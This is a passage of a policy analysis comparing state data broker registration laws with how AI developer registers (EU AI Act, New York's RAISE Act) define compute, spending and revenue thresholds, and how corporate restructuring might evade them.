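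Vermont's 2026 amendment tightened the direct relationship test but broadened the exemption for public information. The old law exempted public information only if it related to a person's business or profession, while the amended law exempts public information generally, apart from a few categories such as genetic data and intimate images. A site that sells home addresses taken only from property records might therefore have had to register in 2026 but not in 2027.

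### Affiliates, credit bureaus and banks

Companies with the same owner often share data, and some states make exceptions for this. Texas exempts a company that collects data from an affiliate if "a reasonable consumer would expect" the two to share it. Vermont's amended law does not count a transfer to an affiliate as a sale, whatever consumers expect, and treats companies that share common branding as affiliates even if they have different owners. New Jersey's law has no such exclusion, so selling data to a subsidiary counts as a sale.

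Vermont's rule exempts a transfer within a corporate group but not a later sale to an outsider. If a shop sells its customers' data through a separate subsidiary, the subsidiary may count as a broker because the customers never dealt with it. The Texas exemption applies to the whole company, so a similar subsidiary there could claim it even for sales to outsiders. The company itself first judges what a reasonable consumer would expect, and nobody reviews that judgement unless the state investigates.

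Credit bureaus and banks are exempt because federal laws already regulate them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs reports that lenders, insurers and employers use to decide whether to accept an applicant. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs privacy at financial institutions.

Texas exempts a credit bureau "only to the extent" that it does work regulated by the credit reporting law, so a bureau that also sells marketing lists may still have to register. The state fully exempts a bank covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, whatever data the bank sells. Brandmeyer notes that New Jersey extends its financial exemption to affiliates. Vermont's definition of a business, however, expressly includes financial institutions and their parents and subsidiaries.

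A legislature that wants a complete registry is safer exempting only the activity that another law already regulates. If it exempts the whole company, any data business inside that company is exempt too, even if the other law has no rules about that kind of business.

### One weather app in six states

An invented company shows how these rules combine. Drizzle runs a free weather app with 200,000 users in each of the six states with registration laws. It earns 70% of its revenue from advertising in the app and 30% from selling three kinds of data to data brokers and other buyers:

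- Its users' names and email addresses, with the area where each user has been to the nearest five miles. (Oregon, Connecticut and New Jersey have banned the sale of precise location data.)
- Shopping records that it bought from retailers, covering 80,000 of its own users in each state.
- Purchased lists giving the names, addresses and shopping habits of 80,000 people in each state who have never used the app.

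The table shows how each kind of data would affect Drizzle's status if it were the only kind the company sold in spring 2027.

| State | Purchased lists of strangers | Bought data about its own users | Location collected by the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Data broker | Data broker | Depends on how the app collected it |
| Vermont | Data broker | Data broker | Depends on how the app collected it |
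| Texas | Data broker | Data broker | Outside the law |
| Oregon | Data broker | Outside the law | Outside the law |
| Connecticut | Data broker | Probably outside the law | Probably outside the law |
| New Jersey | Data broker | Data collector | Data collector |

The lists of strangers are enough to require Drizzle to register in all six states. Texas requires it because the lists cover more than 50,000 residents. Before September 2025, Drizzle could have argued that it did not have to register there because its principal source of revenue was advertising.

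If Drizzle stopped selling those lists, it could leave Oregon's registry and probably Connecticut's, because everyone in its remaining data is a user who has accepted its terms. California, Vermont and Texas would still require it to register because of the shopping records. New Jersey would no longer treat it as a data broker but would require it to register as a "data collector", a separate category for businesses that sell their own customers' data to brokers.

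If Drizzle then gave up the shopping records too, it could leave the Texas registry, because the app collects location directly from its users. It is harder to predict whether Drizzle would have to register in California or Vermont. A user intends to deal with Drizzle when she opens the app to see a forecast, but she may not when the app records her location at three in the morning with the screen off. A careful lawyer might advise Drizzle to register, but another could reasonably disagree.

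Drizzle could sell data about 200,000 Oregonians, and a resident who searched Oregon's data broker registry would not find its name.

### Texas against Allstate and Arity

A real case raises a similar question about data phones collect in the background. According to the law blog Byte Back, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued the insurer Allstate and several subsidiaries, three of which share the name Arity, on 13 January 2025. Arity sells insurers recommendations on how to price individual customers' policies based on how they drive. It gathers driving data through software embedded in other companies' mobile apps, according to The Record. Arity allegedly paid the apps' developers to include the software, then combined the data it collected with personal data licensed from the developers to work out who was driving.

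The complaint, which EFF quoted, accuses the companies of secretly collecting and selling data on "trillions of miles" of driving. The attorney general's office said more than 45 million people nationwide were affected. Allstate told InsuranceNewsNet (*Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*) that Arity helps people get an accurate insurance price after they consent, and that the process complies with all laws.

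Most of the suit concerns consent and notice under the state's general privacy act and its insurance code. It also claims that Arity should have registered as a data broker because it earned revenue from personal data it had not collected directly from individuals. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate for Unlawful Data Collection* notes that an insurer would usually be exempt from the privacy act, but that the alleged violations arose from Arity's conduct. The data broker law has a similar exemption for financial institutions, so the state has good reason to treat Arity separately from its parent under that law too.

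The "principal source of revenue" test was still in force when the state sued, so it also matters which company the test is applied to. Arity, a data and analytics business, could easily meet it, but the Allstate group as a whole earns most of its money from insurance and would probably fail.

Arity might also argue that it collected the data "directly" from drivers, since the data physically came from its software on their own phones. The state could reply that drivers were dealing with another company's app, and that Arity obtained some of the data from the app's developer. California's regulations would weaken Arity's argument, since a driver who has never heard of a company cannot intend to interact with it.

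No court appears to have ruled on either point, because a dispute over where Texas can sue has held up the case. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that on 10 April 2025, Judge Vince Santini ruled in a one-page order that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over the parent company, Allstate Corp., or over Arity 875 LLC. Neither has its headquarters in Texas. Other Allstate and Arity companies still appeared as defendants in *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (2025), a motion the Texas Attorney General's Office filed that December in the state's appeal.

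The appeals court heard arguments on 21 May 2026 and seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). Arity's lawyer argued that Paxton needed to sue in Illinois, where the company is based, and Chief Justice Scott Brister scoffed at the idea. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Nearly two years after Texas sued, it is still unsettled whether Arity was a data broker. A clearer definition would not have prevented the argument over jurisdiction.

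### New Jersey's duty on suppliers

Data broker definitions usually exclude a company that sells only its own customers' data, even if it regularly sells to brokers. General Motors, for example, agreed in May 2026 to pay California $12.75 million over allegations that it had sold drivers' names, locations and driving data to brokers. Francis notes that the allegations rested on the state's general privacy law, which limits the purposes for which a company may use personal data.

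New Jersey's 2026 law would require a company in that position to register as a data collector, so the registry should include both brokers and the companies that supply them. Someone wondering how a stranger got their address could check whether a shop they use is on the list.

A seller's duty to register depends on whether its buyers are data brokers. A retailer that sells a customer list to a marketing agency has to find out whether the agency is a broker, which depends on what the agency does with the list and whether it has its own relationship with the customers. Brandmeyer expects sellers to need new checks on the companies that receive their data. If the agency misreads the definition and tells the retailer it is not a broker, the retailer may rely on that answer and fail to register too.

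Legislators had little time to work through such problems, because the bill became law two days after its introduction. The law requires registration "annually" but sets no deadline. The fee, which can be far higher than in other states, depends on how many people's data a company sells, but the law does not specify the counting period. A company that sells data about 90,000 people in spring and a different 90,000 in autumn cannot tell whether to pay for 90,000 or 180,000. The definition of a sale also omits exceptions in the state's general privacy act, such as the one for transfers to affiliates.

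In September 2025, trade groups asked New Jersey to narrow the term "data broker" in draft rules under the state's general privacy act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Business Groups Ask New Jersey To Narrow Data Broker Definition* (2025). The new law broadened the definition instead, and the complaints resumed. On 10 July, according to WilmerHale, the New Jersey Globe quoted an unnamed official in the governor's administration who promised that the state would not enforce the law until the legislature had fixed "certain defects".

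The law gave the state 270 days, until 27 March, to set up the registry, so opening registration in April 2027 is not in itself a sign of trouble. The promise not to enforce the law is more damaging. New Jersey has the broadest registration duty of any state, but companies have little reason to prepare for it while the wording may change.

### Telling avoidance from honest doubt

When a company is missing from a registry, the right response depends on the reason. If the legislature chose to exempt it, as Texas did with banks, the company has done nothing wrong and only a change in the law would require it to register. If the company misunderstood an unclear definition, better guidance may be enough. Penalties are most useful against a company that knows it is covered and does not register.

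When the wording of a law favours a company, it can be hard to tell whether the company doubts that it has to register or is avoiding registration. The sponsor of the Texas amendment thought that brokers were exploiting a drafting error. But the statute included the phrase "principal source of revenue", and a company that earned a tenth of its income from data could reasonably argue that the definition excluded it. Some companies probably made this argument in bad faith, but it is not possible to tell which ones from the argument alone.

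A company's registration in another state is better evidence that it should register. A company that registers in California has accepted that it sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, as California defines the term. From January, Vermont will use nearly the same definition, so a company that registers in California and also sells data about Vermonters will struggle to explain why it hasn't registered in Vermont. Its absence from Oregon's registry would be much weaker evidence of a failure to register, because Oregon excludes data about past customers. States that copy each other's definitions therefore make it easier to identify companies that have no good excuse for not registering.

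California, Vermont and New Jersey cover only businesses that "knowingly" collect and sell data. The natural reading is that a company must know it is collecting and selling data, not that it must know the law requires it to register. On that reading, a company that made an honest mistake about the law would still have to register, though an agency could consider the mistake when deciding whether to fine it.

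A company that believes it is exempt from registering does not normally file anything, so agencies often learn its reasons only after they open an investigation. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for the most powerful models. A developer must notify the Commission even if it wants to argue that its model is an exception, so the Commission knows which company is claiming an exception and why.

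## Choosing the measure that brings an AI developer into the registry

Any register of AI developers needs a test for who must register, usually called a trigger or threshold. The EU's test is a single number, 10^25 training operations, so it can require a developer to notify the Commission before arguing for an exception. Training compute is the most common choice, but a legislature could also use a developer's total compute, research spending, revenue or model test results, or let a regulator pick the developers.

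*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, recommends choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the law. It then considers when the figure first becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Verification matters a great deal for a register. The working group warned that a law may fail through "widespread null compliance" if companies alone decide whether it covers them, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI law.

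| Trigger | Who can measure it | When the figure is available | How a developer could stay just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | The developer, and in part the data centre's owner | An estimate before training, a total afterwards | Stop the run early, or leave some operations out of the count |
| Total compute | The developer and the companies that rent it chips | At any time | Let a partner do some of the work on its own chips |
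| Research spending | The developer's accountants | A budget at the start of the year, a total at the end | Record research costs as the cost of serving customers |
| Revenue | The developer's accountants, and the public if the company is listed | After the year ends | Live on investors' money and put off selling anything |
| Tested capability | The developer, and outside testers who have access | Mostly after training | Test less, or test badly |
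| Designation | The regulator | After the regulator learns of the model | Keep the model inside the company |

### Counting the operations in a training run

A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or other chips. A 90-day run (7,776,000 seconds) on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilisation, uses about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. That is about six times the EU's threshold but below New York's. With 50,000 chips, the total is about 1.6 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

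The developer could also keep its 20,000 chips and reach 10^26 by training for 145 days. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs.

If the developer rents its chips, the data centre's owner knows how many the developer used and for how long, but may not know the utilisation. If the developer of the 50,000-chip run reported 25% instead of 40%, its reported total would drop to 9.7 × 10^25, just short of New York's threshold.

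A regulator could catch this by calculating the training compute a second way. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The two methods should roughly agree, so a large difference would be a reason to question the developer. But someone has to follow up, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU and US rules and the UK's voluntary approach all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures.

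For the newest models, outsiders have to guess at all four numbers. The LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* includes an estimate that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations. The estimate assumes that Anthropic used the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation for three months. It also assumes training with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second. With more precise 16-bit numbers, it can perform about half as many. New York's definition doesn't adjust for precision, so two developers that use identical chips for the same time could report totals that differ by a factor of two.

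People also disagree about which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the difficulties. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so the developer repeats some of the work. A developer may devote many operations to a technique that doesn't improve the model. And if models begin to learn continuously while customers use them, it will be hard to say when training ends.

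Laws only partly settle which computing counts toward the total. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the EU includes generating synthetic data (training material that another model writes) and probably fine-tuning, whereas Biden's executive order left fine-tuning unclear. New York expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count most of the computing a project used, including repeated work and discarded attempts, because leaving those out would let a developer omit a substantial part of what it did. It would exclude the computing behind existing open resources and activities meant only to reduce risks to society. Counting failed work is the safer rule for a register, because a developer allowed to deduct it could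 exclude almost any work by calling it a failure.

### How many models and developers are above the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more. They came from 12 developers, including Huawei, Mistral and Saudi Aramco as well as well-known American companies. Only two models appeared to exceed 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

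Epoch's researchers searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. Where a developer had published enough detail, they calculated the compute from the model's size and data or from its chips and training time. Where it hadn't, they often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They used it to estimate OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. An average error in either direction would put the true figure at 2.9 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^26, so an official using this method could not have told whether GPT-4.5 was above New York's threshold. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but the researchers could not be sure.

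Two forecasts extend these counts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then distributes the models expected each year across sizes up to that maximum, in roughly the proportions seen since 2010, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total computing AI companies use, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release and divide that share among large and small models as developers did from 2017 to 2023.

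| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (count) | 33 | 2, one of them speculative | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | – | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

The forecasts are consistent. If Epoch's middle figure grows at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts rest largely on the same database, which contains only announced models, so they leave out models that a company trains and keeps to itself, which a regulator would find hardest to spot. They also don't count later versions that a developer fine-tunes from the same original.

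These numbers are more of a problem for the EU, which lists models, than for New York, which lists companies. One company can produce many models, and OpenAI accounted for eight of the 33. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so New York's list will probably be short for years.

### Why a fixed threshold becomes less accurate

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold every 17 months. Another LessWrong estimate, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations. It projects a model of 2 × 10^28 in 2028, which would be 200 times New York's threshold.

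Legislators could address this by raising the threshold every year or two, but a higher threshold would miss more of the strong models that developers have learned to produce with smaller training runs.

A developer can build a more capable model without a larger final training run by training more efficiently. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements to the training method that its competitors had found through experiments. Those experiments use a lot of computing power, but a count of the computing used in the final run may leave them out.

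Reinforcement learning has had a similar effect. In this stage, a model attempts problems such as mathematical proofs or programming tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful methods more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that work after the initial training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, and by mid-2025 observers put it at 10% to 20%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that used this method, outperformed many larger frontier models in coding and mathematics. Epoch thinks its training compute was probably below 10^25 operations, so neither the EU's threshold nor New York's would have covered it.

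In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which may belong to another company. Most of the computing went into the large model. The EU's compute total should include the operations used to generate the training examples, but it is much less clear that it includes those used to train the large model. New York dropped its test for distilled models from the final version of its law.

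Developers can also apply the computing later, when somebody uses the model, by letting it work through a problem at length or having it produce many answers and choose the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary code did not address this. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that does much more work on each answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the EU's phrase, compute "used for its training", would have to be read very broadly to cover such work.

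Mythos and GPT-5.5 are not in doubt if the estimates are even roughly right, but models a little behind them are. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best openly downloadable model at cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A legislature that raised its threshold to 10^27 to keep up with the largest training runs could easily leave out a model like that.

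Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, but nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest run. If it is Grok 4, which Epoch lists as the largest known at about 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and covers the 20,000-chip run described earlier, but if it is Mythos 5, the threshold is 1.3 × 10^26 and does not cover that run. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing a threshold each year, but it would need a working register first.

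### Testing the model, or letting a regulator choose

If regulators are worried about what a model can do, the obvious measure is its performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition keeps up with progress without amendment, and it covers cheap models that perform well. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests but can rarely check a count of training operations.

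However, the result usually comes too late for a register of training runs. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments use compute because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then somebody may have stolen it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would reward developers for not looking for them. A company could stay below such a threshold by running fewer tests, and the public would then know less about the model than it would without the law.

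The EU combines its compute threshold with designation by the Commission, which can cover a small model that becomes unexpectedly popular. One of the Act's criteria for designation is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a developer cannot know in advance that the Commission will designate its model, so if a register relied on designation alone, no company would have a duty to come forward, and the register would list only what officials had already noticed.

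### The case for covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should mainly cover large developers. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) They think regulating AI developers is more like regulating banks than approving medicines. The US regulates banks largely as institutions, because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. It approves medicines one by one, because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory.

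Their case rests only partly on the weakness of compute thresholds. Their other arguments would hold even if compute measured capability perfectly. They argue that some dangers do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a developer's training methods, or a disloyal employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above the threshold. Deciding what counts as a new model is also getting harder, because developers keep fine-tuning and combining the ones they have. If the law covers the company, officials don't need to decide this, because they can require the company to report at regular intervals on whatever it is training or using.

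Their suggested trigger covers anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on advanced AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because plans count, the law could cover a company before it starts a training run. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and say that legislators could use spending on compute instead. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a training compute threshold, because the leading companies change less quickly than their models.

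Anthropic's spending casts some doubt on that expectation. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In 2023 it might well have been below the $1 billion threshold, although it was preparing Claude 3 Opus, released the following March, which Epoch estimates took more than 10^25 operations to train. By 2026 it would have passed the threshold even if only a tenth of its compute spending was for research. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, not much slower than training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that the names at the top change slowly, but the level of spending that separates those companies from the rest rises quickly.

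Companies can dispute the size of a research budget, just as they can dispute a count of operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers. The same chips can do both, so a company just above $1 billion could move some of the cost from research to serving customers. The paper's definition of covered research depends on whether the developer aims at abilities comparable to human thought, which a company's lawyers could also dispute.

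The sum is also high compared with the cost of a single run. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on the assumptions above, so a company could do several in a year without reaching $1 billion. The California working group raised a related objection, that thresholds based on company size can miss small developers with influential models, such as DeepSeek. This is a good reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan, but it doesn't support compute thresholds, since no DeepSeek model was among the 33 that Epoch placed above 10^25.

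Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their own proposal. A company could divide its research among several legal entities, though they think courts could deal with this. They worry more that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders. They say they have no very good answer to this, but they argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

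A threshold based on a developer's total compute would avoid some of the accounting problems of a training threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a regulator could check their figures against invoices from the companies that rent it to them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it studied, had 615,000. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. A total compute threshold would also cover the compute used to run models for users, which a training threshold excludes.

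The test would work less well for Google and Meta, which own their chips and use many of them for other things. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders can't tell how Google divides its chips. Unless the law limited the test to companies that train models, it would also cover some that only run other companies' models.

The most serious problem with using a company-level trigger for a register is that it works best at identifying companies everyone already knows. Any new information would have to come from requiring listed companies to report particular training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach allows for such a requirement but does not depend on it.

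### Which developers the revenue condition leaves out

New York's register already lists companies, but only those with both a training run above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to measure because accountants calculate it every year and publicly traded companies publish it. Its weakness as a measure is that a developer can train a powerful model long before it sells anything, or without ever selling anything.

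Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case. Its founders said in 2024 that they would release no product until they had built a superintelligent system, and within months they had raised $1 billion. At $140 million per training run, such a company could train several models above 10^26 operations without having to file a statement with New York. Counting affiliates' revenue helps cover some young companies. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, but Elon Musk also controlled X, whose revenue would probably have counted.

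The test has no exception for foreign developers, but it is harder to apply to them. New York would struggle to check the accounts of a private company in China. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, which can bring millions of users but very little revenue. It is unclear whether publishing a model online counts as deploying it in New York. An American company that only hosts the model does not have to register, so New York offices could use a powerful foreign model every day without any company being registered for it.

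Legislators clearly meant to leave out small companies. Morrison Foerster describes the change to a revenue test as narrowing the law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan give the usual reasons for exempting start-ups, which are that rules cost them proportionally more and that officials have limited time. But a developer that can pay $140 million for one training run can afford to register its name and address. Leaving out rich companies with low revenue seems to be a side effect of using a test designed for heavier duties than registration.

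A better defence of the revenue test is that a company with few customers has fewer ways to cause harm. This is reasonable for misuse by the public, but not for the risks from developers' internal use of their models, which the Act also covers. Only large frontier developers must send summaries of those risks to the state, so a laboratory that uses its models only internally, and therefore earns little, does not have to send any.

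The old Texas test for data brokers covered only companies whose principal source of revenue was data, so it included a small firm that sold nothing but data and missed a large company that sold data as a sideline. New York's test for AI developers has the opposite flaw, since it covers Google, however small a share of its income comes from AI, and leaves out a small firm that works only on AI.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

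Researchers have not settled on a single measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some favour compute thresholds, some reject them and others would use them only alongside a closer measure of risk. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each for its own purpose. Compute has wide support as a preliminary screen. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call a compute threshold a filter that should lead to further scrutiny, and the California working group, which is more critical of compute, accepts it in that role.

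Registration is a form of screening, so a modest compute threshold works better for a register than for a safety rule. If the threshold covers a few harmless models, their developers fill in an unnecessary form, but if it misses a dangerous model, officials may not hear of it until something goes wrong.

A second measure can make the register shorter if the law joins the two measures with "and", or more complete if it joins them with "or". New York uses "and", so a developer that misses either condition need not register. Under "or", a start-up with a very large training run would have to register even if it missed the other condition. With revenue as the second measure, "or" would be absurd, because every large company in the state would have to file. It would work with Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, which counts only spending on AI research. A developer would then register if it trained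 a model above 10^26 operations or spent more than $1 billion on such research. They mention combinations of both kinds. The Commission's power to designate developers also works as an "or", and it is the only one that can cover a developer that falls below every threshold in the law.

The measure still needs careful wording. Texas covered data brokers that met either of two revenue tests, but its definition of a data broker also required them to meet a main-business condition until the legislature removed it.

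## Writing the AI definition so that restructuring does not avoid it

In New York, whether a company counts as a frontier developer depends on how much computing power one "person" has used. A corporate group could split a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations between two subsidiaries and argue that neither used enough to count. The group's revenue would make no difference, because the revenue test applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer.

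No developer appears to have reorganised itself to avoid the law, which has not yet taken effect. But data broker laws leave companies several legal ways to avoid registering, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Way out for a data broker | AI counterpart | New York's wording | Drafting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary: share or sell data through an affiliate | Split a training run between affiliates | Counts affiliates' revenue, but not expressly their compute | Count the whole group's compute |
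| Main-business test: earn most revenue elsewhere | Say the model is for one specialised job | No main-business test, but the model must be general by design | Ask what use the developer could foresee |
| Knowledge: deny "knowingly" selling strangers' data | Deny intending to pass the threshold | Intention matters until the run passes the threshold | Ask what a reasonable developer would expect |
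| Exempt sector: be a bank | Train through a university or research body | Exempts academic research at the state's universities, and all of Empire AI | Exempt the activity, not the organisation |
| Bought-in input: resell bought data about existing users | Buy or download a model and train it further | Counts toward the model, but perhaps not toward the buyer | Add up all the training behind the model |
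| Outside the state: hold no data on its residents | Train and use the model elsewhere | Covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | List each link to the state that counts |

The main-business test is the least worrying of these, because New York covers a car maker or hedge fund that trains a frontier model and has enough revenue. A company could still argue that it designed its model only to write software, not for the "generality of output" the law requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause for a spending threshold would make this harder. It covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a general model, so a company couldn't rely on its own description of the product.

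Research exemptions need more care. The EU's AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This is reasonable for a university laboratory, but an AI company that kept its strongest model in-house and used it only to research better models could claim the same exemption. A register meant to include internal models should not copy that wording.

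### One model, three companies

Suppose a group called Northlight consists of a parent and three subsidiaries. Northlight Base trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations. Northlight Tuning trains that model further with 0.6 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning. Northlight Sales sells access to the result, including to customers in New York. The group earned $2 billion last year.

The finished model is probably a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) counts later modifications toward total training compute, so the two stages add up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

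It is much less clear that anyone is a frontier developer. The definition covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to do it. Base used 0.9 × 10^26, Tuning used 0.6 × 10^26, and Sales trained nothing. On a literal reading, none of the three is a frontier developer, even though a frontier model is on sale in New York.

The state's best reply is that "person" includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies that pass a model from one to the other under a single plan look like such a group. Together they used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and if Northlight's revenue is counted, they would be a large frontier developer. The state could also argue that the parent company used all the computing power through its subsidiaries.

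Northlight would answer that the legislature mentioned affiliates in the revenue test but left them out of the compute test. Courts often treat an omission like that as deliberate. The state's reading seems to me to fit the law's purpose better, but it doesn't clearly fit the wording better, and a company that wanted to delay could contest it for a long time.

California would have a harder case. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, has the same tests for compute and revenue, but its definitions section does not define "person". The state would need another legal basis for combining the two companies. Without one, Northlight would escape the duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, which matter more than registration.

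The EU's definition works better in this example. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, a "provider" includes a company that has a general-purpose model developed for it and markets it under its own name. Northlight Sales would therefore be the provider if it sold the model under its own brand, even though it trained nothing. The EU's lower threshold also helps, since Base's work alone is nine times the threshold.

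### The undefined term in New York's penalty clause

New York's daily fine may not apply to Northlight Sales, even though it deploys the model. The penalty paragraph in the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) depends on the undefined term "large frontier model", which matches neither "frontier model" nor "large frontier developer".

The phrase most likely means a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, so the state still has to show that Northlight is a large frontier developer. If "large" is a slip and the paragraph covers every frontier model, the fine is still for failing to file "as required by this section," and the section requires only large frontier developers to file.

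The same paragraph contains another mismatch. The ban covers activity "in whole or in part" in New York, while the penalty mentions only activity "in part". Read literally, the penalty would not apply to a developer that did all its work in the state. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, but courts tend to read penalties narrowly, so a legislature should settle the question in the text.

The state may be able to get around both errors by using a different section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" the Act requires. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document. The simplest fix would be for the penalty paragraph to repeat the wording of the ban, which applies to a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or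 operates a frontier model, in whole or in part in New York.

### Counting a group's companies together

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who expect courts to cope with companies that split themselves up, mention four existing doctrines:

- Veil piercing, by which a court holds owners responsible for a company they have misused.
- Substantive consolidation, by which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies.
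- The integrated enterprise test, by which labour law treats closely connected companies as one employer.
- Common control tests, which banking regulators use to decide who really controls a bank.

They add that bad-faith restructuring would be obvious in AI, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. This is probably true of a well-known company. But the first two doctrines usually apply after something has gone wrong, and they require a judge to examine the companies' conduct closely. They are a poor basis for a filing duty, because a company has to work out for itself whether it must file before it trains a model.

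A safer definition would count the combined compute and revenue of companies under common control. The EU made a similar fix to a different rule in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of many AI systems when the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. A group can therefore no longer change its supervisor just by putting the model in one company and the system in another.

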